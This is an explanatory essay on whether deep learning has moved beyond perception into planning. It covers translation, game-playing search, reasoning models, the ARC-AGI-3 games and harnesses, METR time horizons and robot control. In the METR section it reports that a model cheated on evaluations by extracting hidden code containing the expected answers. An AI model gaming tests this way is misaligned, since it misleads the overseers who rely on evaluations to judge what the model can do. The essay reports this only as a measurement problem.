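Translation fits the 2016 list of perceptual successes less well than speech and vision do. Cameras and microphones produce raw numbers, whereas a translation program starts with words, which are already a description. Long before anyone applied deep learning to translation, people disagreed about whether a program must also understand what the words describe.

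### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on one sentence from a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they already know, without being told the sizes in the story, that a toy box fits easily in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

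One common reply was that a program should consider more of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered with a second pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words occur nearby must choose the same meaning of "pen" for both and get one wrong. Others proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel objected that this would require a universal encyclopedia, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical". Nobody could even list what people know, because someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

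Bar-Hillel was right about what the sentence requires, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the knowledge down for the machine. A network trained on enough text learns much of it from what people have written about boxes, pens and children. His sentence is no longer a good test because it is so famous that the answer may be in a language model's training data.

The argument for calling translation perception is that a network can learn it the way it learns to label photographs. The network trains on sentences paired with their translations and learns to map one to the other, without a reward or a goal in the world. A bilingual person translates a simple sentence as easily as they recognise a face, so translating one also passes Ng's one-second test. Even choosing between the two meanings of "pen" resembles perception, because the reader is working out which object is there.

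One argument against counting translation as perception is that a translator's choices depend on facts absent from the input and on the translation's purpose. A contract and a joke should be translated differently, and a translator may have to rewrite a whole sentence to keep its effect. If translation still counts as perception, then perception includes much knowledge of the world. Otherwise, deep learning already had a success outside perception in 2016.

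### Translating one short sentence

Starting in 2014, researchers built translation systems from two connected networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the words of the original sentence into lists of numbers, much as an image encoder does with patches of a picture. The decoder then produces the translation one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the original sentence and the words it has produced so far.

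Attention links the two networks. For each word of the original, the decoder computes a score, turns the scores into weights α with the same formula that gives an image network its category probabilities, and forms a weighted average of the encoder's lists *h*:

*c* = α₁*h*₁ + … + αₙ*h*ₙ

The French for "I miss you" is "Tu me manques", which reverses the roles and literally means "you are lacking to me". Suppose that, for the first French word, the scores are 2 for "I", 1 for "miss" and 2 for "you". The weights are then 42%, 16% and 42%, so the decoder draws equally on "I" and "you". Suppose also that it gives "Je" (I) a probability of 0.50 and "Tu" (you) 0.45.

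A decoder that always takes the most likely next word starts with "Je", which has a probability of 0.5. If the most likely continuations are "te" at 0.5 and then "manque" at 0.6, it produces "Je te manque", which means "You miss me" and has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial translations at once. If it keeps two, it starts with "Je" and "Tu", extends both, and retains the two most likely results at each step. If "Tu" has a probability of 0.45, followed by "me" at 0.9 and "manques" at 0.95, the correct translation, "Tu me manques", has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.38, so beam search selects it.

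Beam search is planning on a very small scale, since the program chooses its first word by considering what could follow it. But it looks only for a probable sentence, which may not be a good one. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched every possible output of a translation network instead of keeping a few candidates. They found that the most probable output was empty for more than half of the test sentences. Ordinary beam search worked partly because its limited search missed these empty outputs.

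### The dispute over human parity

Google's 2016 translation system used an encoder, a decoder, attention and beam search. Google reported that it cut translation errors by an average of 60% compared with the older system, which pieced translations together from stored phrases. That figure is actually the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For Chinese to English, people rated the old system 3.69 out of 6, the new one 4.26 and human translations 4.64. For English to Spanish, the new system scored 5.43 and human translators 5.50. The raters judged single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites.

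In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had matched human translators at translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual raters gave both its system's translations and a professional translation about 69 points out of 100, and the difference was not statistically significant. These raters also judged each sentence separately.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators as judges. When asked which translation of a single sentence better preserved the meaning, the judges chose the machine's 50% of the time and the human's 41%. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human's 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Some errors can't be seen within a single sentence. In one article, Microsoft's system gave the same feature of the messaging service WeChat three different names.

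Another problem, which Antonio Toral and colleagues found in 2018, was that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English. Translators use simpler phrasing, which makes such sentences easier to translate back into English. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Parity in 2018 therefore held for isolated sentences, many of them unusually easy, but not for professional translation.

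### Machines against translators in 2025 and 2026

The annual conference WMT runs the field's main competition. The 2025 competition, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), avoided both problems found in 2018. All the source texts were originally written in the source language, and judges saw each passage in the context of its document. For most languages, the judges marked errors and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The scores can be compared within a row of this table but not between rows.

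| Translation | Best machine system | Its score | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
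| English to Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. The professionals' work did not go through the checks that a published book or sworn translation receives, so a score of 70.5 for Russian probably reflects hurried work as well as good machine translation.

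The judging was also uneven. A researcher who checked the Serbian results found invented words that the judges had left unmarked and correct passages they had marked as wrong, and then re-annotated 40 documents from scratch. Gemini had errors in 5.8% of its words and the human translator in 7.8%, although the human produced slightly more exceptionally natural Serbian passages. This supports the official ranking of Gemini above the human, at least for one language pair and one annotator.

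Machines failed most clearly where there was little text to learn from. Translations into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya, were largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili, a language from a different family. But the human translation scored just as badly and the judges agreed with one another very little, so the Maasai scores don't reliably show how far machines lag behind people. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write the standard Arabic of books and newspapers. Systems also had considerable trouble with sports terms in Icelandic, and most of those translating product reviews into Russian or Serbian treated the writer as a man.

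Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. The best system for Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction but 71.0 on speech. Some of what looks like poor translation is therefore poor speech recognition. Other errors did not come from the input. On English sentences chosen because they are difficult to translate into Russian, even the best systems made the same mistakes as student translators, keeping the English word order or a set phrase when the sentence needed rephrasing.

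For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) added instructions to each text, for example to write formally or to follow a glossary, and counted ignoring them as an error. The right output now depends on what the user wants, which moves the test further from a fixed mapping between languages. Human translation is also disappearing as the standard. WMT encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, and ten of the language pairs had no human translation.

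In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built substitutes for the missing translations by generating many candidates with seven models and selecting among them with automatic scorers. In 154 of 3,277 documents, the candidate first selected appeared to be in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian because the scorers rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. After the team added a penalty for the wrong language, human judges rated the substitutes level with the best competing systems when the chosen candidate came from a leading model, but up to 17 points behind them when it did not.

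### Whether thinking first improves a translation

If translation were purely perceptual, extra reasoning should add little. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) found this with four models from 2025, each of which translated slightly worse on average when it wrote a chain of thought first. Claude 4 Opus's score fell from 80.4 to 80.1 and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.7 to 74.9. The models' reasoning mostly went through the text segment by segment and rarely included alternative wordings. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) likewise reported no significant benefit across ten language directions.

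Rajaee and colleagues then had a translation model write a draft and revise it three times, first for accuracy, then for fluency, then for any remaining errors. Fewer than one document in ten improved substantially, so most text apparently needs only one pass. Training a reasoning model on the cases that did improve raised its scores, so deliberation can help in the form of drafting and revising. The smaller differences in this study deserve caution because it relied on the automatic scorer xCOMET. Kanojia and colleagues found that when a version of xCOMET ranked the best translations, its rankings agreed only weakly with people's.

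Newer models seem to gain more. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, rival general-purpose models scored higher on the 2026 WMT texts with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 83.7 to 92.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 85.9 to 89.5, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges. Under a separate judge from OpenAI, the gains were only 4.3 and 1.4 points. For translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, reasoning raised Kimi's score by 14 points under the first two judges but lowered it slightly under the OpenAI judge. Reasoning probably does help current models with difficult text, but the size of the benefit is unclear from such scores.

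Some competitors now search on a larger scale than beam search did. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a series of complete translations, each refining the earlier ones. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for a winner. On the previous year's texts, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. Translation thus seems to be a single learned step for easy text, with some room for planning when the text is hard.

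### A design made for translation

The encoders and decoders of 2016 processed a sentence one word at a time, so information about the first word had to pass through every later step. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, removed this word-by-word processing and relied on attention throughout. In their design, the Transformer, each word draws directly on every other word in the sentence, and during training the computer processes all the words in parallel.

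*Attention Is All You Need* was mainly about translation. Its model, the Transformer, scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the best earlier result. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. In 2018 OpenAI kept only the decoder half and trained it to continue ordinary text, producing the first GPT language model. Later reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, are based on the same design, as are many newer systems for recognising images and speech.

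The 2016 claim may therefore have been a fair description of what deep learning could do at the time but a poor guide to what would come next. Work on translation, one of its three examples, produced the architecture behind later progress in planning. This supports the biologist in Alexander's essay, who expected planning to come from modest changes to the networks that already handled perception. The engineer can reply that attention was a real invention, and that turning a text predictor into a planner required further training methods. But nobody designed the Transformer to plan. Translation offered millions of paired sentences and a quick automatic score, which made it a convenient task for developing a general method of handling sequences, whether or not it counts as perception.

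## Planning, from board games to language models

The claim that deep learning had hardly advanced planning had a possible counterexample from the start. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. A Go player has around 250 possible moves each turn, and choosing well requires anticipating the opponent's moves many turns ahead. Whether AlphaGo counts for or against the claim depends on which part of that work its neural networks did.

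### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

DeepMind built AlphaGo around two networks. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted their next move 57% of the time. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and its games supplied training positions for the value network. The value network estimates who will win from a given position and expresses that estimate as a single number. Both networks process the board much as an image network processes a small picture.

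A tree search connects the two. The program starts from the current position and simulates a line of play, choosing moves for each side in turn, until it reaches a position it has not examined before. The networks evaluate that position once. The program adds the result to the running average of every move along the line and begins the next simulation. At each position on the way, it picks the move with the highest total of

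*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that used the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of simulations that have continued from this position. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have rarely been tried, and the constant *c* sets its size. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 16 simulations from a position with three possible moves.

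| Move | *P* | Tries (*n*) | Average result (*Q*) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The search follows B, although the policy network gave A twice the probability. Suppose the opponent has a strong reply, and the value network scores the resulting position at −0.60. B's average falls to (4 × 0.20 − 0.60) / 5 = 0.04 and its total to 0.25. A's total is now 0.31, so the next simulation goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

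AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, kept this method but learned without human games. It had the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and played against itself. After each game, training moved the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the share of simulations each move had received. Search finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to predict the search's results gave the next search a better starting point. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a thousand-game match against Stockfish.

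### Hand-written search, learned judgement

Programmers wrote AlphaGo's search, including the formula, the tree and the averaging, as ordinary code. They also coded the rules of the game, which served as the world model. Training changed neither. The networks supplied the judgments a strong player makes at a glance. Someone who thought deep learning was good only at perception could therefore describe AlphaGo as excellent perception attached to an old planner, which is close to how Darwiche described it.

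DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo Zero, a version from October 2017, give a rough idea of how much the network and the search each contributed. They use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero rated 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without any search, and 5,185 with search. The original AlphaGo of 2015, which beat the European champion, rated 3,144 with its networks and search together. Both sides of the argument could fairly cite these ratings, because one pass through the newer network played nearly as well as the whole older program, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

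The next program, MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, also learned the world model. AlphaZero's search needed the rules to compute the position after each move. MuZero's search used three learned functions instead. The first turned the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second took that list and an action and predicted the next list and any reward. The third produced move probabilities and an estimate of the eventual outcome. Training compared only the predicted rewards, outcomes and moves with the real ones, so the lists did not have to depict the board. They could leave out anything irrelevant to the decision, such as scenery in a video game.

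MuZero equalled AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. The search was the only part still written by hand. But each game required training from scratch, with up to 20 billion frames of play for an Atari game, and every game came with a score. A system that needs that much practice at one task is of little use for planning a journey or repairing a program it has never seen.

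### How language models came to plan

By contrast, language models had learned about thousands of activities from text, but they produced each word in a single pass, with no search. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that including a few worked examples in the prompt led large models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. One model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. Writing out the steps gave a model more computation per answer, but it did not yet amount to reliable planning, because a model that imitates worked solutions seldom detects errors in its own.

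Reinforcement learning on checkable answers went much further. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a full recipe in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A program then checks whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests, and gives a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Each solution's advantage *A* compares its reward with the rest of the group:

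*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two solutions out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right ones each get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every token of a solution more or less likely in proportion to the solution's advantage. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems the model solves only some of the time.

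DeepSeek's first reasoning model was trained without anyone grading the individual steps of its work. It still began to recheck its work and abandon failing approaches, without any examples of how to do so, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When a model tries an idea in its chain of thought, follows it for a few lines, hits a contradiction and turns back, it is doing a kind of search. These models learned how to choose which branch to examine next, whereas in AlphaZero a programmer had fixed the rule.

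Tools changed planning by letting a language model see the result of one step before choosing the next. The model writes a command, the harness (the software around the model) runs it, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. A coding agent can run its code and read any error message, so it doesn't have to predict whether the code will work. On a long task, though, the record of commands and results outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the harness also has to store notes or summaries of what the model has done.

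### Blocksworld in disguise

For several years the best-known evidence against language models' ability to plan came from PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. In its main puzzle, Blocksworld, the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Each move can lift only one block, and only if nothing is on top of that block. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 problems.

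The researchers then gave the puzzle's moves and facts unrelated names, such as "attack" for "pick up", but kept the logic the same. A conventional planning program works just as well on this version because it never uses the meaning of the words. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved one problem in 600. It had evidently relied more on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks than on working out consequences.

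Reasoning models overturned most of this. In September 2024 an early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on harder problems from a planning competition, again including Blocksworld. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still reduced the models' scores, but by less than in earlier studies. All these problems begin with a complete statement of the rules and the goal.

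### A test with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games in which the player is told neither the rules nor what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed the games and describes them in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the instructions to a model amount to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

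In one public game, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching a moving marker rotates the symbol, each step uses energy, and refuelling stations work only once. The player has to discover all of this by acting.

The foundation lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, building a model of how the game works, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Goal-setting here means only discovering what counts as winning. The instructions already tell the model to win, so a high score is no evidence about how well developers can give a system the right objective. The games are designed to demand little of perception. One early harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, so the model must have been able to make out the grid. The same harness left it at 0% on another.

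The score measures efficiency. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. Trial and error therefore earns almost nothing, even when it eventually succeeds.

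ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%," but this reflects whether people can finish the games more than how the typical player does. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two out of about ten people finished each game. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. The human action count for a level comes only from those who completed it. A model that scores 100% has therefore clearly outperformed an ordinary member of the public, who would often get stuck.

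### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's own results list, which has one figure for each release, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal reports the results with and without a provider adapter, a harness that uses the AI company's own system for storing a model's earlier reasoning.

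| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | no result |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no result |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even the 62.7% score is a stronger performance than it looks, because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that used about 26% more actions than people on every level would get that score.

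Some of the rise may reflect practice on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' own colour numbering in its chain of thought, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones, but developers have been able to generate imitations since March. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that models whose training data ended before the release still score at most 30% in the basic harness. Newer models are also better in general, so this doesn't establish that practice caused the difference, and no outsider can say how much it contributed.

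The ability has also spread quickly to small systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard within nine hours, on one graphics card and without internet access. The entry used an open Chinese model, compressed to fit on the card. The agent tried a few actions at a time and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that it could consult after its earlier messages were gone. A year earlier, the winner of a preview contest had scored 12.58% with a network that mainly predicted which actions would change the picture.

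### Why the harness matters so much

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores are 37 points apart. The model was the same, but the two harnesses retain different information. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, an adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had looked into the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to lost memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), relays that the model still had access to its past actions and short notes, but not the plan that had led to them, so it had to work out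 the game again before each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including what the model had learned in the first levels.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut with a summary. In its own runs, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first. Chollet accepted the change. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test but considers general settings that any customer can use fair if the settings and costs are public.

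An agent can follow a multi-step plan only while it still has the plan, so planning depends on memory. The results fit this explanation. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that on the runs both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, as one would expect of a model that has to reconstruct its plan at every turn.

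Her headline goes too far, however, because both the model and the memory had to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory in OpenAI's runs and reached only 38.3%. The runs may not have used the same games, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. The newer model also scored eight times as much as the older one in the standard harness.

Harness designers can also supply some of the planning. In Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, the language model writes its understanding of a game as a computer program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays all past actions through the program and reports every wrong prediction. Once the program predicts the past results correctly, a conventional search uses it to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The harness then carries out the plan one step at a time and stops as soon as a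 result differs from the prediction.

On the public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5 from 58.7%, its score in an ordinary coding harness, to 99.2%. Zeng and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using a weaker model on the ten longest games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules described in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
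| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check after each step | 52.4% |

Checking each step mattered most. Without it, 58% of all actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan, and in one game the agent went back to a refuelling station that no longer worked and ran out of energy. The search mattered when the agent knew the rules but had to combine them. On one level, the agent's program had predicted all 252 earlier steps correctly, yet the agent took 233 actions when it worked out the route by itself and 65 with the search.

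ARC Prize refuses to rank results on the public games, because designers can fit a harness to games they have seen. Schema's results on other tests reduce this concern. On a set of 21 text games with hidden rules, it raised GPT-6 Astra from 11 wins to 19 at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort, it raised wins only from 19 to 21, so the strongest model needed little help from hand-written search when it had plenty of time.

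### What Marcus conceded and doubted

Gary Marcus, whose 2018 paper had predicted trouble with planning, responded to GPT-6 Astra's results on the day the foundation published them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was most pleased that, according to the foundation's analysis, it had turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them, with abbreviations for the level, the direction of a part and the length of a mechanism. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which use explicit symbols and rules to represent things, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built them.

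He questioned how far the ability extends. He called its robustness the key question, expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and suspected that the model would do best where a program can check the answer. OpenAI had published little about how the system works and had given early access only to enthusiasts. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks on which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. He labelled the whole post very tentative.

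This only partly vindicates Marcus. Schema's results confirm that explicit rules help, but he objected in 2018 that deep networks lacked the structure for planning, and here a deep network wrote that structure in its own notes. ARC Prize gave it no tools, but a company can run its own tools behind the interface. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a separate symbolic component, so the missing technical detail Marcus complained about also matters for judging his own argument.

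### How long a task a model can finish

The games on ARC-AGI-3 take people minutes. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures planning over longer periods by asking how long a task would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates the human time *t* for each task, lets a model attempt them all, and fits a curve to its successes. In simplified form the curve is

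probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours and β equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

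In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), who has since joined METR, had predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the intervals are wide and METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

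Cheating and an uneven scale also complicate the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how those runs were counted. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

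A model's horizon can lengthen without any improvement in its planning. Suppose a task has many steps and one uncorrected slip ruins it. A model that slips on average once in 100 steps has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If it slips once in 1,000, it has the same chance of finishing 693, even though its ability to look ahead has not changed. METR's tasks allow models to correct mistakes, so the measured horizons depend on planning, reliability, knowledge and recovery from error.

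The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) describes its main suite as tasks that draw on the skills of software engineering and research. In July 2025 it compared nine benchmarks from different fields. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the horizons of the best models were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. For Tesla's driving software, the distance between human interventions doubled less than once a year. Those levels are now out of date, but the pattern counts against the 2016 claim, because models did best on long tasks in text and worst on tasks that required vision or driving.

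### The mathematics of 2026

Proving a theorem requires long-range planning. A mathematician picks intermediate results that would together imply the theorem, tries to prove each, and changes the plan when one fails. Marcus had expected deep networks to handle this kind of hierarchy poorly.

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of points and links that stays connected whichever single link is cut, some collection of closed loops uses each link exactly twice. Proofs on two much more famous subjects followed in the autumn. OpenAI produced one for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers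 are spread. None of these proofs could have been copied from a textbook, so they can't be explained by recall of familiar solutions, as GPT-4's results on Blocksworld could.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers think these proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration, provided someone has first stated the problem formally. Proving a mathematical conjecture is an unusually clear goal. The rules never change, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a proof is either valid or not. Alpöge also contributed to the Riemann proof, so the machine did not do all the planning. The organisers intend their next test, ARC-AGI-4, to measure whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

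### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most jobs lack such a clear goal. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if a program can check exactly whether their answers are right. The second condition arises because the models are trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and without a check there is no reward. Decisions about how to plan a research programme or run a department can't be checked quickly, and a bad one may come to light only years later.

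In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's tests, as well as some that call for judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Ability on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on the judgement tasks. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

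Not all of this is due to planning. Grading an argument requires no plan. A model that designs a useless evaluation may have carried out a sensible sequence of steps towards something nobody wanted, which in the terms of the kettle example is a fault in the objective. The judgement tasks are also few and concern one organisation's work, so they support general conclusions less well than the 228 tasks in the older suite.

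In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

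## Controlling robots and cars

GPT-6.2 Astra also leads a robot-control software index compiled by the company Playground. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on one test with real robots, the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. The games of ARC-AGI-3 pause until the player acts, but a robot arm keeps moving while its software computes the next action, so the software has to meet a deadline many times a second.

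### The old pipeline

For decades, roboticists divided the work among separate programs. Perception software estimated where everything was, a planner computed a path for the arm, and a controller moved the motors along that path. For each joint, a simple controller repeats a calculation such as

torque = *K*ₚ · (target angle − actual angle) − *K*_d · (speed of the joint)

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring. The second slows the joint so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose the constants *K*ₚ and *K*_d to suit the arm.

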